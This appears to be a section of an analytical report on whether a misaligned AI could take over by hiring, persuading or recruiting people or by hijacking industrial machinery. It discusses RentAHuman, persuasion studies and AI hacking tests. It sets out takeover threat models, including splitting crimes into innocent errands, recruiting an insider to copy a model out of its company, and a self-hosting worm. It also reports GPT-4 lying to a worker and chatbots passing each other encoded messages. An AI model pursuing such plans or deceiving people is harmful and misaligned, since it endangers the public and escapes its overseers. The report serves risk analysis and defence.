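Kokotajlo's choice of cases is a harder problem. He predicted from the other two conquerors that there would be a third in the same period, and then found Afonso, whom he had not heard of when he began writing. This is some evidence that such conquests were not flukes, but a search for successful conquerors misses the expeditions that failed.

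Cortés also arrived with an army, which an AI would not have. A commenter on Lee's 2023 essay says that Europeans who had reached America without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make guns from scratch. Cortés's soldiers won battles early on, which gave local rulers a reason to join him. An AI could offer money, inventions or good advice instead, but it would have no troops to protect anyone who risked joining it. The conquests are good evidence that a small, strong group can multiply its power through allies, but weaker evidence about a group that starts with no force. The conquerors also continued to need local people to farm, mine and build for them.

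### Whether Stalin is a fair parallel

Joseph Stalin had no private army either. People who compare him with an AI point out that he did not have superhuman intelligence, and that his colleagues could have removed him if they had recognised in time how much power he was gathering. An AI's overseers might also fail to recognise its growing power in time.

The usual reply is that Stalin started from the inside. As General Secretary of the Communist Party he already had a lot of power, and he spent years promoting loyalists and making and breaking alliances. Trotsky and others had done much to win the civil war, so Stalin took over a state that already worked. Someone can accept all this and still expect an AI to take over as Stalin did, slowly and from within.

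The parallel with Stalin is fair for an AI that a government already trusts to draft its decrees and recommend its appointments, but poor for one that has escaped with some money and a few rented servers. Stalin held office in his own name, but even the trusted AI would probably need a person to hold office for it, and that person might decide to rule alone.

### Keeping allies loyal and quiet

Criminals already make money online, rent servers under false names and buy property through front companies. Karnofsky's plan is most likely to fail at keeping many people loyal and quiet until the headquarters can defend itself. Cortés had an easier task, because his allies fought openly and the Aztec capital fell about two years after he landed, but some allies still deserted him.

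An AI building weapons in secret might need longer. If 1,000 people knew the truth, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any given year, the chance that all of them would stay silent for three years would be about 5 per cent. The AI could reduce the risk of a leak by telling almost nobody, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. But a man who rents a warehouse for what he believes is a trading firm has no loyalty to the AI, and he may ask questions or quit if the work becomes strange.

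A leak would not necessarily end the plan, because the authorities would still have to believe it and find the right buildings. Karnofsky thinks people might see AIs at a headquarters gathering resources and acting unethically, and still not understand how large the threat was.

The promises are also hard to believe. Once the AIs had won, they would no longer need their allies, and no court could make them keep their word. Tlaxcala's experience with the Spanish is a good reason for caution. Threats work only while the victim thinks the police can't protect him. In experiments, AI has been persuasive in conversation, but an ally would have to stay persuaded for years while able to talk to friends and perhaps other AIs. In the 2026 debate with Cotra, Lee doubted that people taking an AI's orders through earpieces "would put up with that".

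If the plan became public, many allies might change sides. Karnofsky warns that revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once people see a chance to win. A reader replied that people could turn on the AIs just as quickly, and would have more reason to stay united than the sides in a civil war, since almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover. The reader admitted that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is far from perfect.

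An armed headquarters would still be vulnerable to a blockade. It would need fuel, spare parts and new chips, and unless it could make them all itself, governments could stop the deliveries without attacking it.

The AIs could avoid many of these difficulties by joining one side of an existing conflict, as Cortés did. Karnofsky mentions a deal with a government as one way to protect a headquarters. A government at war might openly provide land, electricity and soldiers in return for better weapons or strategy, and its police could keep people quiet. A few well-placed allies can matter more than thousands of secret ones. Robert Clive won Bengal for the East India Company in 1757 largely because the commander of the ruler's army had agreed to change sides. But a government that sheltered the AIs would know where their servers were, and could switch them off unless it depended on them.

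## RentAHuman: AI agents that pay people for physical tasks

Karnofsky's plan depends on people who will work for a client they never meet. Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has offered such people to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, founded the site with Patricia Tani and built the first version in a day and a half. Agents have used it to get physical jobs done, but the known jobs are mostly trivial, and people have often helped the agents behind the scenes.

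### How an agent hires someone

*At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains how AI agents hire people on the site. A developer first connects an agent to the site through its API (a way for one program to send commands to another) or through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving AI models outside tools. The agent can then search profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. If one person looks suitable, the agent messages them. Otherwise it posts a public listing, called a bounty, and chooses among the applicants.

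The site holds the fee in escrow until the job is finished. The worker does the job and uploads proof, usually a photograph that records the time or place. The agent checks the proof and releases the payment in cryptocurrency or through the payment company Stripe.

In February 2026, an agent posted a listing for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes another agent that was helping to run a convention and paid a person to bring more beer when it detected that supplies were running low. Neither job needed a robot, and the workers needed to know only the task and the fee.

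### Sign-ups and finished jobs

Profiles are free to create, so the number of profiles is a poor measure of work. Becher counted more than 590,000 in March 2026. The platform's own figure in July was 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, listed 787,000 in early December. Sign-ups had therefore almost stopped by the autumn.

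The number of jobs on offer is also easy to misread. Two independent researchers, Mehta and Deshkumar, downloaded every listing they could see on 20 February (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). They found 303, while the home page advertised 12,049 bounties. The 303 listings had places for exactly 12,049 workers, so the larger figure probably counted places. One listing that offered 500 people a dollar each to follow a social media account would have added 500 to the total.

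There is even less evidence of finished work. Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. If each job took an hour, that would be less than a year of full-time work for three people. Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 listings marked as completed, but 35 had never filled a place. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. A researcher had downloaded the site's unprotected data in February, and every profile showed zero bookings. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates. The bookings field may have missed jobs that people got through public listings, so this doesn't prove that nobody had worked. In December the home page still showed no count of finished jobs.

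Reece Rogers, a journalist at *Wired*, tried to earn money on the site for two days and made nothing. He set his rate at $5 an hour, and no agent contacted him. He then applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and heard nothing back. An agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic for an AI startup. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

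By the end of May the site had more listings, but people had posted most of them. YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, all but one of them from RentAHuman. More than half were already cancelled. Removing advertisements and other listings that offered no task left 779. The site labelled the client as a human in 676 of these and as an agent or bot in 71. Fewer than half of the 779 tasks involved doing anything in the physical world. Among the agents' listings, 75 per cent did, but these came from only about 20 account names, so a few busy accounts could explain the difference. Two rival sites were almost empty in both May and August.

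RentAHuman has also found steadier customers in AI and robotics companies, which pay for data collection. It joined the startup programme Y Combinator in spring 2026 with a team of three. Its Y Combinator profile, *RentAHuman*, mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat and paid data collection, such as recording household chores to train robots. Some people on the site are therefore helping to train robots that could later do such work without them.

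### How much people did behind the scenes

The best-known case of an AI recruiting a worker predates RentAHuman. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, the model wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should hide that it was one and invent an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle.

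The researchers had pointed the model to TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, so the test is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have hired anyone by itself. It is better evidence that a simple lie can reassure a suspicious worker.

Three years later, an AI agent still had human help. In March 2026, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman used RentAHuman to hire a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea. Its anonymous operators told the reporter that the idea and almost all the decisions were the agent's own. But Wilkins reports in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* that they also told the agent what the worker's photographs and video showed, because it couldn't see them. Many models could already read images, so this was a limit of the operators' set-up. The agent announced that it had paid $270, but the worker complained that he had received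 nothing.

Some jobs seem to have involved much less human help. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the 303 listings they studied came through the API or the Model Context Protocol. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. A system called GroundAssist paid people to phone a public library and send the answers to web addresses where software could collect them. Some of these addresses worked only on the computer that had posted the job, which suggests no person was meant to read the replies. But a person may still have written the program and chosen the library.

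Andon Labs, an AI startup in San Francisco, has tested something closer to lasting employment. In April 2026 it opened a shop, Andon Market, managed by an AI called Luna that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Luna hired staff, and in August it decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and needed a reminder. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out.

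The shop is better evidence than an errand, because an AI directed the same people for months. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account that the shop had no customers and fast-growing losses. Andon Labs had earlier helped to build an AI-run vending machine, which went bankrupt after journalists persuaded the AI to give away its stock. Andon Labs can cover such losses, but an AI working in secret would have to pay its staff with money it had earned or stolen.

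### Splitting a crime into innocent errands

Luna's staff know that they work for an AI. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit a crime through workers who don't know what their work is for. The agent would divide the crime into small tasks and hire a different person for each one on a site such as Fiverr, Upwork or RentAHuman. In one of his examples, the tasks include renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each task is legal, but together they prepare for an attack.

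JURIST's commentary describes a scenario in which an AI agent splits the surveillance of one person into separate tasks. One worker confirms when somebody leaves a building each morning, another photographs an address that the same person visits, and a third notes which car is parked outside a house at night. The agent can combine their reports to find where the target lives and works, although none of the workers agreed to follow anyone.

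This method suits spying better than building. An agent can combine observations by itself, but it needs someone to assemble the parts of a weapon, and that person sees more of the plan than the people who bought the parts. The agent could disguise the assembly too, as in Yudkowsky's scenario with mail-order proteins, but only if the finished object looks harmless.

Krook then asks who would be guilty under English law. Courts have long had a rule for "innocent agents", people who carry out a crime without knowing it. In an old case, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife, because he had used her to commit a crime she knew nothing about.

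The rule works because someone further up the chain is guilty, but if an AI invented the plan, there may be no guilty person. Suppose a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The law doesn't treat the agent as a person, the user never intended a crime, and the developer may not have foreseen one. Workers who knew nothing are innocent, although those who deliberately avoided finding out may not be.

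Krook considers whether the user, the AI, its developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios. Only one of the 20 results is a clear case of guilt, for a user who orders a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and in the other nine he finds that the party is not liable. That count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine results are for the AI itself, which no court could usefully punish anyway.

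His proposed reforms would make the humans involved more careful. Users and workers would be liable for commonly known risks even if they meant no harm, and deliberately breaking an AI's safeguards would become a crime. Developers would be responsible for harm to society as a whole. Fear of a lawsuit might lead a company to examine what its agent is buying. He rejects punishing AI systems, partly because they can be copied or restarted under new names. Fear of prison also wouldn't stop a misaligned AI.

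### What a workforce would cost

An AI would also have to pay its workers, and the bill depends on how many it needs. The following figures are only illustrative. They assume a wage of $25 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, which is roughly a full-time job:

- 1,000 people × 2,000 hours × $25 = $50 million a year.
- 10 million people × 2,000 hours × $25 = $500 billion a year.

An AI might be able to raise enough money to pay 1,000 people for a year. The language model on X that attracted more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency could have paid that many people $25 an hour, if it had been free to spend the money. That is enough people to rent warehouses, install servers and run several front companies. Many specialists would charge more and would be hard to find on a site that sells one-hour errands, but ordinary recruitment agencies supply them.

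Only a handful of companies take in $500 billion a year, so an AI could not secretly use stolen money to employ the people who keep power plants, mines and chip factories running. But it wouldn't need to as long as the ordinary economy kept paying them. Almost all of these workers already have employers, however many of them AI turns out to need. Households pay power engineers through their electricity bills, and companies that buy chips pay the people who make them.

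An AI could therefore hire a small team to help it seize power, but to stay in power it would have to keep the wider economy going. The engineers work for wages because they can spend them on food, rent and other things that people provide. If the AI killed or ruined most of those people, $25 an hour would buy very little, and the engineers would have less reason to work. The AI could feed and house them itself or threaten them, but it would then be running a command economy, which takes far more organisation than hiring strangers online.

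### What could stop an AI from hiring

Identity rules are the most obvious check, and so far RentAHuman has applied them mainly to workers. In the May listings, 31 per cent of tasks required workers to prove their identity. Clients faced looser checks. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that had come through the software channels. An agent can register its own account or link itself to a human operator, according to pkgstats' *rentahuman-mcp*, a page about the site's software. If linking to an operator were compulsory, there would be a person to question when a job looked suspicious. A misaligned AI might still borrow or steal somebody's identity, as human fraudsters do.

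Payment companies can also stop a job before it begins. A writer for JURIST found that RentAHuman's payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which can usually be traced to an account holder. When he signed up from Iran, RentAHuman told him that bounties were not available there. A platform could block unidentified agents in the same way if it could recognise them. Spending limits on an agent's wallet would make it harder to pay a large workforce unnoticed, but cryptocurrency makes the money harder to trace.

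Platforms could also screen the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that searched for signs of abuse, such as requests to create accounts in bulk or to continue the conversation on another service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with only one false alarm. But the researchers had already studied those listings when they wrote the rules, and they admit that a careful client could evade the rules by rewording a request. A crime divided into errands that each look harmless would also pass such a filter. A platform that compared all of a client's jobs might see the pattern, unless the agent spread them over several accounts or sites. Legal liability would give platforms a reason to look for abuse, which they may not have if their terms of service put all the risk on someone else.

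Workers are the last check because they can refuse a job, but many may need little persuading if it pays. In February, 87 people applied to a listing for creating Google accounts in bulk, and 79 applied to one for help with the one-time codes that protect other people's logins. Some applicants might have backed out once they understood the job, but the client would have had dozens of others to try.

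## Experiments on whether AI can persuade people to act

People on RentAHuman run errands for a fee, but a takeover might also need people who will break the law, keep a secret or stay loyal for years. How many people an AI would have to persuade, and to do what, depends on its plan. It might need one insider, such as an engineer at an AI company who copies the model onto outside servers. Karnofsky's headquarters might need a few thousand committed helpers. An AI that rules through a government needs millions of people to keep going to work and not resist.

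The insider takes a large risk, but the AI can choose him from many candidates and may need him for only an afternoon. The committed helpers have to stay loyal for much longer. Members of the public take no risk, and the AI may need to shift their views only a little. Researchers have mostly measured how much one conversation persuades the average stranger, so their results apply most directly to the public and least to the insider.

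### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

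The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including a top prize of £1,000 for most groups. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. Even so, AI moved people about 13 points more than the control conversation did, a larger effect than any human group had.

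| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the slower pace. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were bad at telling which claims were false.

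An AI that can lie freely would therefore lose little by lying in a short conversation. But presenting many facts is most useful on subjects that people haven't thought much about, such as the details of a policy, and an engineer who hesitates to steal a model probably already has enough facts.

Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. An AI that needed a person's help for years would have to keep persuading them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

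### From opinions to donations and signatures

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The researchers offered participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later and found no detectable effect of either the canvassers or the AI.

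In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models urge them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The petitions were on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the larger of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

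The methods that won the most signatures differed from those that changed the most minds. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Studies of opinion are therefore a poor guide to how many people an AI could get to act. An AI looking for helpers would probably do better to search for sympathisers, such as people who already believe that AIs deserve rights, than to convert opponents.

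The researchers also included a task that took some effort, in which participants could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the cause. The AI conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. Clicking is very different from committing a crime, but this result is a reason to doubt that the large effect on signatures would carry over to harder work.

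A change of belief may also lead to little action. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could both raise and lower belief. But arguing for a conspiracy had little effect on the practice social media posts that participants then wrote, and a later correction reversed the change in belief.

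### Eight weeks of hidden argument

An AI that wanted a compliant public might avoid open argument and slip its views into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. They divided participants at random into three groups:

- One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
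- Another group had an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of hidden argument. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points.

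One likely reason is that people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, and an argument has to be mild to stay hidden. An AI trying to influence a whole country in secret would face both problems too. A shift of 1 point could decide a close election, so hidden influence might still help an AI put its preferred candidate in office, but it would not make a hostile public accept being ruled by an AI. However, the experiment covered only one policy over eight weeks, and nobody has tested what an AI could do over several years if it also chose people's news.

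Open persuasion is much stronger, but people have to agree to the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because chatbots can't force anyone to talk to them. People also resist more when they know a chatbot is meant to persuade them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants first saw a card that revealed the chatbot's persuasive purpose and exact instructions, and the chatbot had less effect on them. Even a little teaching about AI can help people resist, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

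### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Several campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections saw how much this matters when they used AI agents to text voters, who were not paid. *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. But only 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted replied, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Of those who replied, 10 to 20 per cent continued the conversation for an hour or more.

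Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which better arguments don't reduce.

An AI would have much less trouble getting the attention of someone who already works with it. An engineer at an AI company may talk to its models all day, and they may have her colleagues' names and details of her projects and complaints. But the company can keep the transcripts, so an AI that tried to recruit her in those conversations would leave a record.

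### Users who campaigned for a chatbot

Some people spend hours talking to chatbots without being paid. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, one of its models, in August 2025, many users grieved as if they had lost a friend or a lover. They campaigned to get it back, and OpenAI restored it within days. The users had changed a company's decision about which model to run. A misaligned AI might want people to do this, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned it.

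The following month, Adele Lopez's *The rise of parasitic AI* (2025) described users who did much more. Lopez had looked through hundreds or thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found people who believed they had "awakened" a character in their chatbot, usually GPT-4o. They posted its manifestos, started forums for it and shared prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Some relayed messages between two chatbots. In one such exchange, the chatbots switched to an encoding that the users probably couldn't read, so the users may not have known what they were passing on.

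This is weak evidence about how persuasive chatbots are. Lopez recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between about 2,000 and tens of thousands in total. She went looking for striking cases, and Reddit shows only the people who post. She had few full transcripts, so it is often impossible to tell whether the chatbot led the user or the user coaxed the chatbot. Some users had started with a prompt someone else wrote to produce this behaviour. One commenter challenged her claim that most cases were harmful and asked whether she had any data beyond her own impression. The follow-up post *Persona Parasitology* tries to work out what her comparison with parasites would predict, because most earlier discussion had only described what was happening.

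If her account is broadly right, some people will work unpaid for a chatbot for months, which no experiment has come close to showing. But the work was legal, and they did it at home and in public. Helpers like these would be of little use to an AI that needed secrecy, because they posted so often that moderators on ordinary forums removed their messages. Many also returned to their old interests after August.

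### From small favours to serious risks

No ethics committee would let researchers test whether an AI can persuade people to commit a serious crime, so the studies measure low-stakes actions. Applying their results to risky actions depends on argument rather than direct evidence. A participant who gives 21 pence more is giving away money the researchers have just given her, while an engineer who copies a model could lose his career and go to prison. The engineer also has time to think it over after the conversation, unlike people who sign a petition at the end of a seven-minute chat.

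Averages can also understate the danger. The average person would refuse to send their savings to a stranger, but online fraudsters make a living from the few who agree. Extremist groups fail with nearly everyone they approach over the Internet, yet they still recruit people who then risk their lives. Text can be enough to get some people to do dangerous things, although it often takes weeks of contact and a person who is lonely, angry or short of money.

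Current models can at least ask a stranger for help. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that a model had done so using false identities.

An AI could also begin with a harmless favour and gradually ask for more. In the petition experiments, a strategy of this kind raised the signing rate by 20.6 percentage points, but it was tested only in one short conversation, and the act requested was legal. If the requests continued over months, each one would give the helper another chance to back out and more to tell the police, although by then he might be afraid of being charged himself.

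### Many approaches and few recruits

The usual reply to this is that the AI doesn't need to persuade the average person, because it can approach millions of people at once and needs only a few to agree. Suppose it sends messages to a million people and gets the 1.7 per cent reply rate of the midterm campaign. Suppose also, using invented figures, that one in 1,000 of those who reply agrees to do something illegal, and that one in 1,000 reports the approach.

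- 1,000,000 × 0.017 = 17,000 people who reply.
- 17,000 × 0.001 = 17 people who agree to help.
- 17,000 × 0.001 = 17 people who report it, on average.
- 0.999^17,000 = about a one in 24 million chance that nobody reports it.

So the reply is right that a tiny success rate can produce a useful team, but at the same rates someone would almost certainly report the message. Even if only one in 10,000 of those who replied reported it, the chance of at least one report would be 82 per cent. Sending more messages doesn't help, because the number of reports grows with the number of recruits. To find 1,000 helpers at these rates, the AI would have to approach about 59 million people and could expect about 1,000 reports.

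An AI that needs only one insider has much better odds than one that needs several, because it can approach people one at a time and stop when somebody agrees. If each person is as likely to agree as to report the AI, it has an even chance of finding one helper before the first report and about a one in 1,000 chance of finding ten.

The AI could improve these odds by choosing people who already sympathise with it and hiding its purpose until late. Someone who drops out after two friendly messages has little to report. Many reports would also go uninvestigated, since the police already receive more complaints about online fraud than they can handle, and a single complaint might expose only one false account. But the police would be more likely to notice a thousand complaints describing the same unusual request. Once they knew about the messages, they could answer some themselves, and the AI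 would have to work out which of its new helpers were officers.

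## Hijacking machines that already run on software

An AI that breaks into the software controlling a machine can use the machine without paying or persuading anybody, which avoids the risk that someone it tries to recruit might go to the police. Engineers call much of this equipment operational technology. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft from the American standards agency, applies the term to programmable systems that monitor or change something in the physical world, such as industrial controls, transport systems and the door locks of large buildings. The new draft extends its coverage to farming, freight rail and ships.

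Most of these machines work in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the pressure in a pipe. A small industrial computer, called a controller, compares the reading with a setting an engineer chose, and signals an actuator to open a valve or slow a motor. Operators watch from a control room and can change the settings. An intruder who can change the settings or the controller's program can also move the machinery.

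Power grid operators use software to open and close circuit breakers many miles away, and factories use it to time conveyor belts and presses. A modern car has dozens of small computers, some of which help control the engine and brakes, and many manufacturers can send it new software over the mobile network. In 2015 two security researchers interfered with a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Tractors can steer themselves by satellite, and some dealers can lock them remotely. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery from a Ukrainian dealership to Chechnya but couldn't start it because it had been locked remotely.

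### From the office to the plant

A water company should run its pumps on a separate network from the one that carries its office email and invoices. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to defend networks, describes two test networks that imitate real companies, one with a power distribution system and the other with a water tank. In both, the control equipment sits on its own network and can be reached from the office only through a gateway, so an intruder who had access to all the company's email could still be unable to open a valve.

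Even an intruder who gets through the gateway has to work out which valve matters and what will happen when it moves. Plants differ, and many have safeguards that don't depend on software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller does.

In January 2026 an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into the computers of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. But SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the industrial security firm Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control systems.

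However, many operators don't keep the two networks apart. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 American states. Many of the affected devices should never have been on the Internet, and some had no password. Operators may also fail to notice an intruder. When US government testers attacked two infrastructure organisations, they gained broad control of both organisations' networks, and only one detected them, according to *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026).

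An attacker may be able to stop a plant without reaching its control network. In May 2021 criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Nobody found evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Access to the office computers would not have let the criminals run the pipeline.

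### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian grid

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, showed that code can break machines. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Stuxnet attacked the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, which spin at very high speed to enrich uranium. It changed their speed in ways that damaged them, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Most experts think the United States and Israel made it, though neither government has admitted this.

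The worm still needed a lot of human help. Its makers knew the plant's equipment in great detail. Natanz's control network was not connected to the Internet, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a portable drive, perhaps without knowing it. An AI attacking a similar site might therefore need an insider or a deceived contractor, and would face the problems of recruitment again. A plant already connected to the Internet would be much easier to attack.

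Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months and went on enriching uranium. Engineers in Ukraine recovered faster in December 2015, after attackers opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. An attack would do more lasting harm in a country that had given up those controls and skills.

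### How well AI can break in

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests models by having them attack simulated networks. In December 2026 it published results from its hardest simulation, Zero Energy, which imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute had not planted a weakness for them to find. The typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

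Some of the conditions made the task easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. But they had no passwords or Internet access. The network was smaller than most companies', which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or do damage on a live network. The institute still regards the result as a minimum, because the models may be capable of more than the test required.

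The institute also switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking, so the test is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. It is more relevant to a takeover, because safeguards that make a model refuse a user's request might not restrain a model with its own reasons to break in. The developer could still monitor a misaligned model running on the developer's servers, but not a copy that had escaped.

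Zero Energy contains no machinery, but another of the AI Security Institute's simulations, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Models have found it harder. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test revealed little about how well it could handle the controls. A month later, a newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. According to The Decoder, no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

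| Simulation | What it imitates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Newer Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
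| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | Well-protected company network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Defenders can use the same abilities. Working with Anthropic, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. They finished far sooner than a human expert would have. But an attacker can use a weakness at once, while a plant's operators often can't install a fix until the next shutdown, which may be months away.

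### A worm that runs on the computers it infects

An AI that breaks into machines also needs suitable hardware to run on, as Ord's hidden backup copies do. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype worm that partly solves this problem. The worm runs an AI model on the chips of some infected computers and uses it to work out how to attack others. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, so no AI company can end the worm's access to it by closing an account.

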